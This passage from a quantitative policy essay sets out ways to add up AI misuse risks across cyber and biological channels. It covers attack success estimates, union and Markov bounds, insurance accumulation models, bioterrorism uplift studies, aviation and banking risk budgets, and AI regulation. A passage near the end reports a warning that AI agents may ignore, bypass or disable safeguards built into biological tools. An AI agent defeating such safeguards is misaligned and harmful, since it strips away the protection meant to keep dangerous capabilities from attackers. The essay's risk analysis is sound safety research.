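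Even the 60% is uncertain. It comes from only ten attempts, so its exact 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%, which puts the total between $57.8 billion and $76.2 billion. Success also rises with the computing budget allowed per attempt, with no plateau so far, and the attempts were made on a simulated network rather than a real company's. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiply step-by-step probabilities, mostly borrowed from SaferAI's ransomware model, they get 8.4% for the same quantity, which would make the total $52.4 billion. They do not resolve this sevenfold gap. Their tables contain a similar gap for ransomware against small firms, where the steps multiply to 3.7% but the total uses 30%.

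### Overlap and defence

Anterola and colleagues warn that one of their pathways can lead to another. For example, stolen passwords can enable enterprise ransomware, and a supply-chain compromise can lead to extortion further down the chain. If double counting is the only error, the true total lies between the largest row, $19.2 billion, and the full $67.9 billion.

The lower part of that range is probably too low, because the baseline rows have to add up to $500 billion. If every phishing loss also appears under another pathway, removing the phishing row lowers the added harm to $48.7 billion, but it also lowers the baseline to $420 billion. Scaling the other rows back up to $500 billion raises the added harm to $58.0 billion. Better data on which attacks lead to which would resolve this uncertainty. Anterola and colleagues propose an attack tree, in which each harm appears only at the end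 of the chain of events that caused it.

The calculation also leaves out AI's help to defenders, which is thought to be most mature against the low-skill attacks that make up most of the total. If defensive AI prevented half of the added harm in those four pathways, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If it prevented all of it, the total would fall to $18.25 billion. But better defences would presumably also stop some attacks that would have happened without AI. A 13.6% reduction in the $500 billion baseline would offset the whole $67.9 billion. The total is therefore a gross figure, and it is uncertain whether AI increases or reduces harm on net.

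### From a yearly average to a bad year

Anterola and colleagues compare their total with a reference level of $1 billion a year, which they take from SB 53's limit for a single incident. They call this an order-of-magnitude comparison. Access controls would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring the total down to $1 billion a year.

At exactly 1.5%, the expected total is 0.015 × $67.9 billion, or about $1.02 billion. By Markov's inequality, the probability that added harm reaches $10 billion in a year is at most 1.02 / 10, or about 10%. This bound holds no matter how the pathways and attacks depend on one another, as long as the added harm is never negative.

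That condition is reasonable if added harm means losses from attacks that would not have happened without AI. It fails for net harm, which can be negative. If net harm could fall as low as −$5 billion and still averaged $1.02 billion, the ceiling would rise to (1.02 + 5) / (10 + 5), or 40%. Applying the inequality to all cyber losses would avoid negative values, but with a baseline of $500 billion the ceiling would be far above 100%.

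How close the real probability comes to 10% depends on how the controls fail. Suppose they fail completely in 1% of years and hold exposure to about 0.5% in the rest. Average exposure is still 1.5%, but the added harm in the bad years is $67.9 billion, so the probability of a year with at least $10 billion of added harm is 1%. The probability would reach 10% only if the controls worked perfectly in about 90% of years and let through exactly $10 billion of harm in the others. Average exposure alone cannot distinguish these cases from steady leakage of 1.5%, so auditors would also need to estimate how often a single failure, such as stolen model weights, would remove all the controls at once.

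The 1.5% is an average over attackers as well as over years. Excluding every low-skill attacker would still leave $18.25 billion, so exposure in the other pathways would have to fall to 5.5% to meet the $1 billion reference. Anterola and colleagues' own guesses for a vetted-access programme total $0.32 billion, just over half of it from the large-enterprise pathways. Identity checks exclude amateurs more easily than they do organised groups that can use front companies or hijacked accounts, so controls change which attacks contribute most to the total.

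These estimates don't give the probability of one very large incident. Under public access, the table implies 3,000 extra successful ransomware attacks a year on large enterprises, at an average cost of $4 million. Every attack could cost $4 million, or three could cost $2 billion each and the other 2,997 could average $2 million. The expected total is about $12 billion a year in both cases, but only the second includes incidents that cost more than $1 billion.

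Even after the cut to 1.5%, the expected total implies only that incidents of $1 billion or more average at most 1.02 a year, which can't bound the probability of at least one below 100%. The two pathways with average losses above $1 billion together add 0.0026 successes a year under public access, or one in about 380 years. That figure depends entirely on guesses about rare attacks and leaves out unusually large losses in the other eight pathways. Bounding the risk of a large incident would require the distribution of harm per success, but the table gives only an average.

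### Compound losses

Insurers usually model the number of events and the size of each loss separately. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, apply this approach to catastrophic AI risk. Their starting point is a compound Poisson process,

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of events up to time t and Zᵢ is the loss from event i. Events arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year, and each loss is an independent draw from one distribution with mean ξ and standard deviation σ. The total for one year then has mean λξ and variance λ(σ² + ξ²).

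Unlike Anterola and colleagues' sum, this model gives probabilities for bad years, but it does so by assuming that each row of the table is an independent process with a fixed loss per success. If exposure is 1.5% of the public level, the total has a mean of $1.02 billion and a standard deviation of only about $57 million. Practically the only way to reach $10 billion in a year is a national-scale compromise, which has a probability of about 4 in a million. The Markov ceiling on the probability of reaching $10 billion, using the same inputs, is about 28,000 times as high. The true probability is probably somewhere between the two, because attacks share causes and losses vary, but its position can't be worked out from the figures in the table.

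Carpenter and colleagues also add up several categories of risk. Adding expected losses is valid however the categories depend on each other, but they also add variances, which is correct only if losses in different categories are uncorrelated.

Their main concern is instead that an analyst who relies only on past events leaves out the frequency times the average loss of every catastrophe that somebody has imagined but that has not happened. They put catastrophes that nobody has imagined in a separate category. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios of catastrophes that have not happened, and that insurance underwriters estimate how often each might occur and what it would cost. In their basic model, the underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero, which seems optimistic if all the underwriters rely on the same evidence about what AI can do.

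No procedure can put a number on events that nobody has imagined, so every cyber total discussed here leaves them out. The 10% ceiling, for example, covers only harm through the ten listed pathways. Murray and colleagues say that wholly new kinds of AI-enabled attack would require a different method from theirs.

### When one event hits many victims

Insurers use the term "accumulation" for losses on many policies from a single event. Cyberattacks are prone to accumulation because many firms run the same software. In 2017 the malware NotPetya spread from an update to Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, and the White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

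Accumulation can leave the expected total unchanged and still transform the bad years. Take the 3,000 extra ransomware successes again, at $4 million each:

| | Separate attacks | Shared flaw, 1,000 firms at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of events a year | 3,000 | 3 |
| Loss per event | $4 million | $4 billion |
| Expected yearly loss | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Standard deviation | $0.2 billion | $6.9 billion |
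| Years with a loss of $20 billion or more | Practically none | 18% |

Both columns are compound Poisson processes, so the model can represent accumulation if the analyst counts each shared flaw, rather than each attack on a firm, as one event. This choice also affects legal limits, because each event in the second column would exceed $1 billion if a regulator treated it as one incident, while no attack in the first column would.

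One established way to measure accumulation is to specify a single event and add up every loss it would cause. Carpenter and colleagues describe an example from terrorism insurance, in which a US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb with radioactive material at a named street corner in Atlanta. Each insurer had to include property damage, interrupted business and workers' compensation throughout the affected area. Specifying the event determines which policies pay out together, so no one has to estimate a correlation. A cyber version might specify a flaw in one widely used program and list the customers who depend on it. This method estimates the size of a loss, but somebody still has to judge its probability.

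Insurers can also limit accumulated losses by contract. In 2022, Lloyd's of London told its insurers that their standalone cyber policies must exclude losses from certain state-backed attacks. Policy limits cap an insurer's total payout regardless of how the losses depend on one another. If an insurer has sold 1,000 policies that each pay at most $5 million in a year, it cannot pay more than $5 billion that year, even if every customer is attacked on the same day. Customers still bear any losses above the limits or within the exclusions.

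## Biological misuse, alone and together with cyber

Analysts who model biological attacks have almost no recorded attacks to check their models against, while cyber analysts have millions. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) reports that biological terrorism killed nine people between 1970 and 2019 and that no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic.

Fifty years without such an epidemic are compatible with very different risks. Righetti estimates the chance of one at 0.15% a year without strong AI help and 1.05% a year with it. The probability of fifty years without one would be 93% at the lower rate and 59% at the higher. The record alone supports a 95% upper limit of 5.8% a year, and only if attackers and technology stayed the same throughout.

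Anterola and colleagues estimate harm from biological misuse as they do for cyber, by multiplying attempts per year, the probability of success, and harm per success. In cyber, incident data can correct a bad estimate of any of these terms. In biology, sophisticated attempts are close to nonexistent, nobody has observed a complete attack, and the harm is hypothetical, so experts can refine their judgements but cannot test them against outcomes.

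### A model of lone attackers

Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models a single misuse channel, in which one person or a very small group deliberately causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. The model multiplies six factors:

- how many people have the relevant education and money;
- what share of them could do the laboratory work;
- what share of those would also get past practical obstacles such as the police;
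- what share would try in a given year;
- how likely a release is to become an epidemic;
- how many people would then die.

The first and fourth factors determine the number of attempts, the sixth is the harm, and the other three make up the probability of success.

In the main AI scenario, a system passes two tests. It raises the share of science and engineering graduates who succeed in the laboratory by 10 percentage points, and it helps them write attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory. The table gives Righetti's central figures without and with such a system, and the last column shows their product.

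| Group | People | Laboratory success | Would try, per million a year | Share of yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 74% → 21% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 19% → 60% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 6% → 18% |

(Righetti labels one factor as the share of attackers "caught or otherwise stopped", but the published totals fit much better if it is the share who get through, so the last column uses that reading.)

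AI raises the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.05% (90% range 0.15% to 12.75%). Most of the risk without AI comes from a small group of specialists, while most of the risk with AI comes from a group over a hundred times as large, whose intentions we know very little about.

The factors also reinforce one another. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness to try rises, to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. Righetti thinks it plausible that easier attacks would attract more attackers. If so, multiplying separate averages for attempts and success leaves out the covariance between them.

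Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, but these figures are medians of the simulated results. Medians of different channels cannot simply be added, so an analyst who wants to add biological harm to other harm needs the means. Lognormal distributions with the same medians and similarly wide ranges would have means about four times as high, or roughly 8,000 and 58,000 deaths a year.

The means depend heavily on the worst epidemics. Righetti estimates severity from natural pandemics, for which most sources imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per event. Leaving out events with more than 100 million deaths lowers that average to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

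### What forecasters expect

Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed Righetti's model. Their median probabilities were 0.1% a year without the AI system and 0.6% with it. They had read a draft first, which may have drawn their answers towards Righetti's. Even so, some of their 90% ranges for the same factor did not overlap.

In a larger survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance for 2028, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. These forecasts combine attempts, success and a minimum level of harm, so they can be used to check the whole product but not to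 estimate any one term.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The experts' forecast is not necessarily 1.5% now, because someone surprised that a model passed the test so early might also decide that the test is a weaker sign of danger than it seemed.

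The experts thought safeguards could offset most of the increase. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to do the relevant laboratory work, the experts' median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

The survey and the GovAI model give similar numbers, but they are not independent. Righetti used survey answers to set several factors and recruited the five superforecasters from the survey's participants. The similarity between the numbers is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

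### A trial of one term

Laboratory success is the one term that researchers can test directly and safely. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. (Righetti was also a senior author of this trial.) Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five harmless tasks that stand in for parts of a more dangerous workflow. The models ran without their safety classifiers.

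Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial provides little evidence about modest effects. Hong and colleagues estimate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, the factor was 1.3 (range 0.69 to 2.35).

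Multiplying the central figures in the GovAI model gives a baseline probability of 0.16% a year. If AI raises laboratory success by a factor of 1.3 for everyone except the biology PhDs, the probability rises to 0.18%. A factor of 2.35 raises it to 0.22%. Both are far below the scenario's 1.05%, which assumes an elevenfold gain for graduates and changes in other factors.

The trial's result is some reassurance about the models of mid-2025, but those are now more than a year old. The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and everything that would follow the laboratory work. It did not estimate how many people would try, or how much harm they would do.

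Forecasters had expected the AI group to do better. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the trial's results came out. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters answered again, and their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

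Parry and colleagues also asked what a stronger result would imply. If 5% of people without AI succeeded, the median outbreak forecast would be 0.7% if 25% of those with AI succeeded and 1.3% if 50% did. The forecasters thought that a tenfold rise in novices' laboratory success, from 5% to 50%, would only roughly quadruple the risk. This makes sense if other steps remain hard. Their definition of an outbreak also includes accidents, which novices' skills would barely affect.

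The forecasters disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the outbreak risk at or below 0.005%, and a quarter put it at or above 1%, which is 200 times as high.

### Stages, routes and a missing threshold

Anterola and colleagues estimate the probability that an attack succeeds by dividing the attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplying the stages' conditional probabilities. The main obstacle in some stages is a lack of information, while in others it is physical or depends on hands-on skill.

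This structure limits the effect of help with any one stage. If attackers already pass a stage with probability p, perfect help with that stage can raise the overall probability by at most a factor of 1/p. The limit is 1.25 for p = 80% and 20 for p = 5%. Existing tests mostly measure the informational stages, where AI's gains are largest, and provide much less evidence about the stages where a gain would matter most. Anterola and colleagues warn that design software and laboratory automation are already weakening the physical barriers, so the protection from those barriers may not last.

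Attackers can complete two of the stages by more than one route, and a model that includes only one route for such a stage will underestimate the probability of success. Suppose three routes work with probabilities of 5%, 4% and 3%. If they are independent, at least one works with probability 11.5%, which is 2.3 times the probability for the best route alone. Two such stages would raise the attack's probability of success by a factor of about 5.3.

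Anterola and colleagues' formula assumes the routes are independent. Under the "or" rule for unknown dependence, the probability in this example could be anywhere from 5% to 12%. It would be near 5% if the same lack of skill blocked all three routes, and an attacker with little time might try only one. Experts disagree about whether real attackers have enough interchangeable routes.

They also disagree about the dependence between stages. Conditional probabilities should account for it, but an expert may find it hard to consider only the attackers who have passed all the earlier stages. If 10% of all attackers could pass a stage, but 40% of those who reach it could, an expert who answers "10%" makes the estimate a quarter of what it should be.

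For cyber, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on whether a model can complete a whole simulated attack. They give no numerical threshold for biology because no available test combines coverage of the full chain, acceptance by several companies and room for better models to score higher. They also lack expert estimates of AI's effect on the physical stages and assign no values to the number of attempts or the harm.

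They do describe a possible future rule. It would apply if, at the 90th percentile of simulations based on expert estimates, the probability of success rose by more than a preset factor, such as two. The increase would have to come from the stages that are now the main obstacles.

### The US bioterrorism assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security faced many of these problems in its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, completed in 2006. The department requested an outside review. That review, the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted results, and probability models that were needlessly complicated and far more detailed than the data could support. The department promised to incorporate all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments.

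More fundamentally, the reviewers objected that the assessment did not treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries. This affects any total obtained by adding risks. Suppose an attacker can choose among three kinds of attack, which would cause 100, 90 and 80 expected deaths, and a new defence then cuts the first figure to 10.

| How the attacker chooses | Before the defence | After the defence | Reduction |
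|---|---|---|---|
| Each kind with a fixed probability of one third | 90 | 60 | 33% |
| Always the most harmful kind | 100 | 90 | 10% |

An analyst who holds the probabilities fixed would estimate that the defence prevents 30 deaths, but an adaptive attacker would reduce that to 10. The second row is also an upper bound, because no attacker can cause more harm than the most harmful available option, and one with poor information will often cause less. Totals for AI misuse have the same problem if they assume fixed probabilities but attackers switch channels.

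The criticism of excessive detail is also relevant to AI. If nobody has data for the inputs, a model with hundreds of them mainly makes the guesses harder to find and dispute, even though it may look more rigorous than one with Righetti's six factors.

### Deaths and dollars

Cyber estimates are usually in dollars and biological ones in deaths. One way to add them is to put a price on each death. Righetti uses $8.75 million, which turns the scenario's 12,000 additional deaths a year into about $100 billion. That is more than the $67.9 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues estimate for cyber. At any price below about $5.7 million, however, the biological figure would be the smaller one. (The comparison is loose anyway, since the cyber figure concerns a model that existed in April 2026 and the biological one a hypothetical system.)

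A limit on probability needs no such price. Let C be the highest number of casualties in any single incident during the year, and M the highest property damage. With California's two figures as limits,

P(C > 50 or M > $1 billion) ≤ P(C > 50) + P(M > $1 billion).

This is the union bound, so it holds however deaths and damage are related. It can be wasteful, because a single disaster that passes both limits counts twice. The remedy is to estimate, for each domain, the probability of passing *either* limit, and then add the domains. In an invented example:

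| Domain | Casualty limit | Property limit | Either limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.1% | 0.95% | 1.0% |
| Biological | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Adding the four separate probabilities gives 1.55%, while adding the last column gives 1.3%. Each incident must belong to one domain, and deaths that occur only because a cyberattack and an epidemic coincide need their own estimate.

Markov's inequality also works with mixed units, since the probability of reaching either limit is at most E[C]/50 + E[M]/$1 billion. But it is useless here, because an expected 2,000 deaths a year, nearly all from one rare event, would give a ceiling of 4,000%. For biological risk, the probability has to be estimated directly.

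The published estimates cannot go into the sum unadjusted either. Righetti counts only epidemics with at least 10,000 deaths, the Forecasting Research Institute only those with more than 100,000, and Parry and colleagues only outbreaks with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. An attack that killed 60 people would exceed California's limit but would not count in any of these estimates. A 0.15% probability of the larger event is therefore only a lower bound on the probability of exceeding California's limit, and using it to calculate an upper bound could make that bound too low.

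### When one estimate dominates

Suppose the cyber probability of 1.0% in the example has a range of 0.8% to 1.2%, and the biological probability of 0.3% has a range of 0.01% to 5%. The probability of passing at least one limit is then at most 1.2% + 5% = 6.2%. Biology accounts for less than a quarter of the sum of the best guesses but about four fifths of this upper bound.

| What the analyst learns | Ceiling |
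|---|---|
| Nothing more | 6.2% |
| The cyber probability is exactly 1% | 6.0% |
| The two domains' disasters coincide as often as their probabilities allow | 5.0% |
| The biological probability is at most 2.5% | 3.7% |

Halving the upper end of the biological range would help more than fully knowing the dependence. Further work on the cyber estimate would hardly help.

One opinion can dominate an average as well as a worst case. Suppose eleven equally credible experts estimate the biological probability. Five say 0.01%, five say 0.3% and one says 5%. The average is 0.6%, and the last expert's estimate accounts for three quarters of it. If that expert had said 0.3%, the average would be 0.17%.

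The median is 0.3% in both cases, and would still be 0.3% if the last expert had said 50%. It is more stable only because it ignores how large the highest estimate is. The total depends more on whether that estimate reflects an insight or a mistake than on anything else in the example, and there is no record of attacks to check it against.

### Capabilities that appear only in combination

All these sums depend on each estimate describing the conditions in which attackers will actually operate, but tests of separate AI systems may not capture those conditions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, warns in its July 2026 brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* that combining AI agents (systems that plan and use other software on their own) with specialised AI tools for biology may create capabilities that are "not readily apparent when either is evaluated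 in isolation".

The brief warns that an agent could let less skilled people use existing capabilities by choosing and operating tools that now require expertise. It also warns that combining agents and tools could enable experts to do things that neither they nor the tools could do before. It therefore calls for evaluating agents and tools together. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also lists the integration of language models with biological research tools as a key trend.

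The brief is preliminary and does not measure how large the combined effect is. But it is easy to see how separate tests could miss one. Suppose a harmless test task requires a specialised tool that novices cannot operate:

| What novices have | Share who complete the task |
|---|---|
| Agent only | 1% |
| Tool only | 1% |
| Agent and tool | 30% |

The first two rows add up to 2%, but the third could be higher. The union bound applies only to events in the same scenario, and the two 1% figures come from different scenarios, each missing half of the combination. Knowing more about how the two test results are correlated would not help, because neither test measured what happens when people have both.

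Separate tests are enough to calculate some joint effects. If three systems each double the probability of passing a different stage of an attack, and do not affect one another, the whole attack becomes eight times as likely to succeed. Modest gains reported separately could therefore combine into a large one. But when one system makes another usable, only a test of the two together can measure the effect.

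Safeguards raise the same problem. A safeguard that stops a human novice when the tool is tested alone may fail once the novice has an agent. The Frontier Model Forum cites experiments suggesting that safeguards built into individual biological tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore, bypass or disable them.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Three agents and 20 tools make 60 agent-tool pairs and 570 combinations of one agent with two tools. Developers will have to test the combinations that seem most dangerous, and any ceiling based on their results covers only the combinations they tested.

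## Dividing a risk limit among channels

A company that has to keep the total risk of a release below a limit needs a target for each team. The cyber team and the biology team should each be able to meet their target without knowing what is happening in the other's channels. Risk budgets make this possible by giving each channel a share of the limit.

Let L be the limit on the annual probability of at least one catastrophe, and let bᵢ be the budget for channel i. If every channel stays within its budget and the budgets add up to no more than L, the union bound gives

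P(at least one) ≤ P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) ≤ b₁ + … + bₙ ≤ L,

however the channels depend on one another. Budgets that add up to more than L lose this guarantee, because the catastrophes might never share a year, and the total would then be the full sum.

The guarantee costs very little compared with assuming independence. With ten equal channels and a total limit of 1%, the largest safe budgets are:

| What the company knows about dependence | Budget per channel |
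|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% |
| The channels are independent | 0.1005% |
| The channels have perfect positive dependence | 1% |

Proving that the channels are independent would raise each budget by less than half a percent of its value. Only strong positive dependence would justify much larger budgets.

Budgets don't have to be equal. Suppose that holding channel i to an annual risk of b% costs cᵢ/b million dollars, so that halving the risk doubles the cost. If the cᵢ for three channels are 9, 4 and 1 and the total limit is 1%, equal budgets cost $42 million. Budgets of 0.5%, 0.33% and 0.17% cost $36 million, which is the minimum. (With costs of this form, the cheapest budgets are proportional to the square roots of the cᵢ.)

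A limit on expected harm can be divided among channels in any proportion, because expected harms add exactly. If total loss may exceed a limit in at most 1% of years, each channel can have a budget for its 99% expected shortfall, with the budgets summing to the limit. Budgets for 99% quantiles would not be safe, because the 99% quantile of the total loss can exceed the sum of the channels' quantiles.

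### Separate tests without a total

Suppose a regulator requires each channel's annual probability of catastrophe to be below 1%. A system with ten channels at 0.9% each would pass, but its annual probability of at least one catastrophe could be as high as 9%. That probability would be 8.6% if the channels were independent, and below 1% only if the catastrophes almost always coincided.

A per-channel test also depends on how the analyst draws the channels. Extortion of hospitals at 1.8% would fail the 1% test, but extortion of public hospitals and extortion of private hospitals, at 0.9% each, would both pass, although nobody is any safer. The sum is 1.8% either way. (If the two halves can have catastrophes in the same year, their probabilities add up to more than the original one, so splitting can raise the sum but never lower it.)

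This holds only if splitting a channel doesn't change what counts as a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe meant $1 billion of losses in one channel over a year. A channel with $1.2 billion of losses would count, but if it were split into two channels with $600 million each, neither would. Defining a catastrophe by the harm from a single incident, as in the running example, avoids this.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that companies may "game thresholds or definitions" when regulators sort AI systems into categories. But analysts can also split a channel into narrower ones without meaning to game the test. SaferAI's modellers narrowed their cyber scenarios to estimate them more accurately. Narrower scenarios have smaller probabilities, so a per-channel test gets easier to pass as the analysis gets more detailed, even if the total risk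 is unchanged.

Small increases in risk can also accumulate over successive releases. Ziosi and colleagues describe how developers compare a new model's risk with a shifting baseline, such as their own previous model. If each release is allowed to add at most 1 percentage point of risk, ten consecutive releases that add 0.9 points each will all pass, and the total will rise by 9 points.

### How aviation divided an accident rate

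In the 1960s, aviation regulators had to divide a total risk limit. According to a historical appendix in the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), British regulators certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of these accidents, so all catastrophic system failures together should happen no more than once in 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

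Aviation regulators found it somewhat impractical to check an aircraft's total risk of catastrophic failure, because that meant analysing every hazard. They instead assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each a risk budget of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, an equal share of the total limit of 10⁻⁷. By the union bound, these budgets keep the total risk within the limit whatever the dependence between the failure conditions, as long as there are no more than 100.

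Today's guidance keeps the 10⁻⁹ figure but no longer sets a limit on the total. For catastrophic failure conditions, a manufacturer must show that no single failure can cause one, that each is extremely improbable, and that it has dealt with significant hidden failures, but it doesn't have to add up the probabilities. The FAA may also accept a figure of up to 3 × 10⁻⁹. An aircraft with 300 failure conditions at 3 × 10⁻⁹ each could have a combined rate of 9 × 10⁻⁷, nearly the accident rate that the British regulators assumed for all causes.

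The FAA says its figures are not "accident-rate goals or expectations". It keeps them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. A manufacturer cannot meet the standard by calculation if experience shows that the failure can happen. AI misuse has no comparable service record that could show a risk budget was badly chosen.

Dependence *within* a failure condition still matters, because many failure conditions require several components to fail on the same flight. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to check for anything that could defeat the assumed independence, such as a fire, equipment installed too close together or a shared maintenance error. Under the FAA's earlier *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), designers were to assume that further failures would follow the first one, unless they showed that the combination was extremely improbable.

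### How banks added their operational risks

International banking rules also required a bank that wanted a lower total to justify it. Under the 2006 Basel II framework, large banks could use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against operational losses, such as those from fraud or failed computer systems. SAMA's *Recognition of Internally Determined Correlations* (2006), from the Saudi central bank's rulebook, reproduces the rule for combining the estimates. Banks had to add them, but a bank could use its own correlations if it validated its assumptions and convinced its supervisor that its methods were sound and allowed for uncertainty about the correlations, "particularly in periods of stress".

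The default rule, though strict in form, did not cover the worst case. It added up high quantiles of the individual losses, and the same quantile of the total loss can exceed that sum. With eight heavy-tailed losses like those in Embrechts and colleagues' example, a bank could follow the rule exactly and still hold only about half the capital needed for the worst case.

Basel's rule is now largely of historical interest. In December 2017, the Basel Committee replaced all the Basel II approaches to operational risk with a standard formula based mainly on a bank's income, according to BIS's *Operational risk standardised approach* (2019). The UK will switch to it in 2027, according to ORX's *Prudential Regulation Authority confirms final Basel 3.1 rules*.

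The burden of proof is the part of aviation's approach worth copying for AI misuse. As in aviation, the sum of the channels' probabilities of catastrophe is always an upper bound on the overall probability, but the sum of their harm quantiles can be lower than the same quantile of total harm.

### Overall risk in AI rules and company frameworks

The EU's AI Act contains one explicit provision on overall risk, Article 9(5), which Koessler and colleagues quote. For AI systems that the act classes as high-risk, it requires both the remaining risk from each hazard and the system's "overall residual risk" to be acceptable.

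General-purpose models have separate rules, and the EU's Code of Practice sets out a way to comply with them. According to the text in *AI Act Documents*, companies that sign the Code's safety chapter commit to a framework for ensuring that their models' systemic risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm) are acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the process as identifying the risks, estimating their likelihood and severity, deciding whether they are acceptable, and adding safeguards if they are not.

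The Code seems to require companies to judge overall risk as well as each individual risk. METR's (2025) model framework, which is based on the Code, has the company decide whether each selected risk "and overall systemic risk" is acceptable. The framework's main categories are cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so the overall judgement has to cover more than misuse.

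A duty to judge overall risk is weaker than a rule for adding risks, because a company could find each category acceptable and conclude that the whole is acceptable too. This is the mistake in the example with ten channels. The safety margins in a later version by METR (2025) would not prevent it. If a margin halved each of ten 1% limits, the total could still reach 5%.

Company thresholds mostly work one domain at a time. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of three leading developers:

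- OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels describe what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.
- Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", without a figure.
- Anthropic had no cyber threshold, having dropped the category in February 2026.

None of this wording sets a limit across domains. A model could be just below both a cyber threshold and a biological one, and being close to one would not make the other stricter. Abilities can't be added together because they have no common unit. Expected harms can be, so Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to describing something that could be added, but it would need a number.

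Budgets could still help companies that prefer capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits to help set those thresholds, because risk estimates are too unreliable to decide a release on their own. Suppose a risk model (invented here) predicts that risk from the cyber channels will reach 0.4% a year when an AI system completes half of a set of simulated attacks, and 0.3% when it completes a third. With a cyber budget of 0.4%, the capability threshold is one half. If the biology team then needs 0.1 percentage points of the cyber budget, the cyber threshold falls to one third. The shared budget links the two teams' thresholds, although each team still tests only its own domain.

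### The argument for a worst-case default

When nobody knows how the channels depend on one another, a regulator or company has to choose which figure to compare with the limit. The case for using the dependence-free ceiling has three premises:

1. The limit applies to the whole deployment.
2. The evidence does not exclude the kinds of dependence that would push the total above the limit.
3. Whoever imposes the risk should have to justify a lower figure.

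If all three hold, the ceiling should be the default until someone produces evidence for a lower figure. The default often makes no difference. For the three invented channels, the probability of at least one catastrophe is between 2% and 3.5%, depending on how the channels are related, so a limit of 4% is always met and a limit of 1% is always broken. The default matters only for a limit from 2% up to 3.5%.

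The first premise, that the limit should apply to total harm across channels, seems the easiest to accept, because a victim is no better off if the harm came through a channel that met its own limit. If society tolerates more risk from fraud than from weapons, the channels can have unequal budgets within the same total limit.

Limiting the total to one deployment is harder to justify. Ten companies that each keep to 1% could together create a risk of almost 10%, or exactly 10% if no two could have a catastrophe in the same year. Similarly, a limit on aviation accidents per flight hour allows about twice as many accidents if people fly twice as much. A single company can't solve this problem, so a regulator would have to divide a larger limit among companies. No AI rule described here does so.

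### Are the worst cases too implausible?

Critics of the second premise can object that worst cases are mathematically possible but have little practical relevance. How strong this objection is depends on which total the limit covers.

The ceiling on the probability of at least one catastrophe is barely above the figure for independence, so it can be much too high only if the catastrophes tend to coincide. That may well be true, for instance if stolen model weights would open every channel at once. But a developer who assumes perfect positive dependence to lower the figure from 3.5% to 2% must also accept that it raises the probability of at least two catastrophes from 0.035% under independence to 1%.

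The objection is much stronger for a limit on several catastrophes or on total loss. The worst cases for those limits require contrived patterns, such as catastrophes in B and C that each happen only alongside one in A but never together, and no known mechanism would produce such patterns.

Evidence such as a reliable figure for how often A and B coincide can still justify departing from the default. If the only objection is a feeling that the worst case is contrived, there is no obvious lower figure to use instead. A regulator could reasonably accept weaker evidence for these totals than for "at least one", because their ceiling is more likely to be far above the true risk.

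### Who should have to justify the lower figure?

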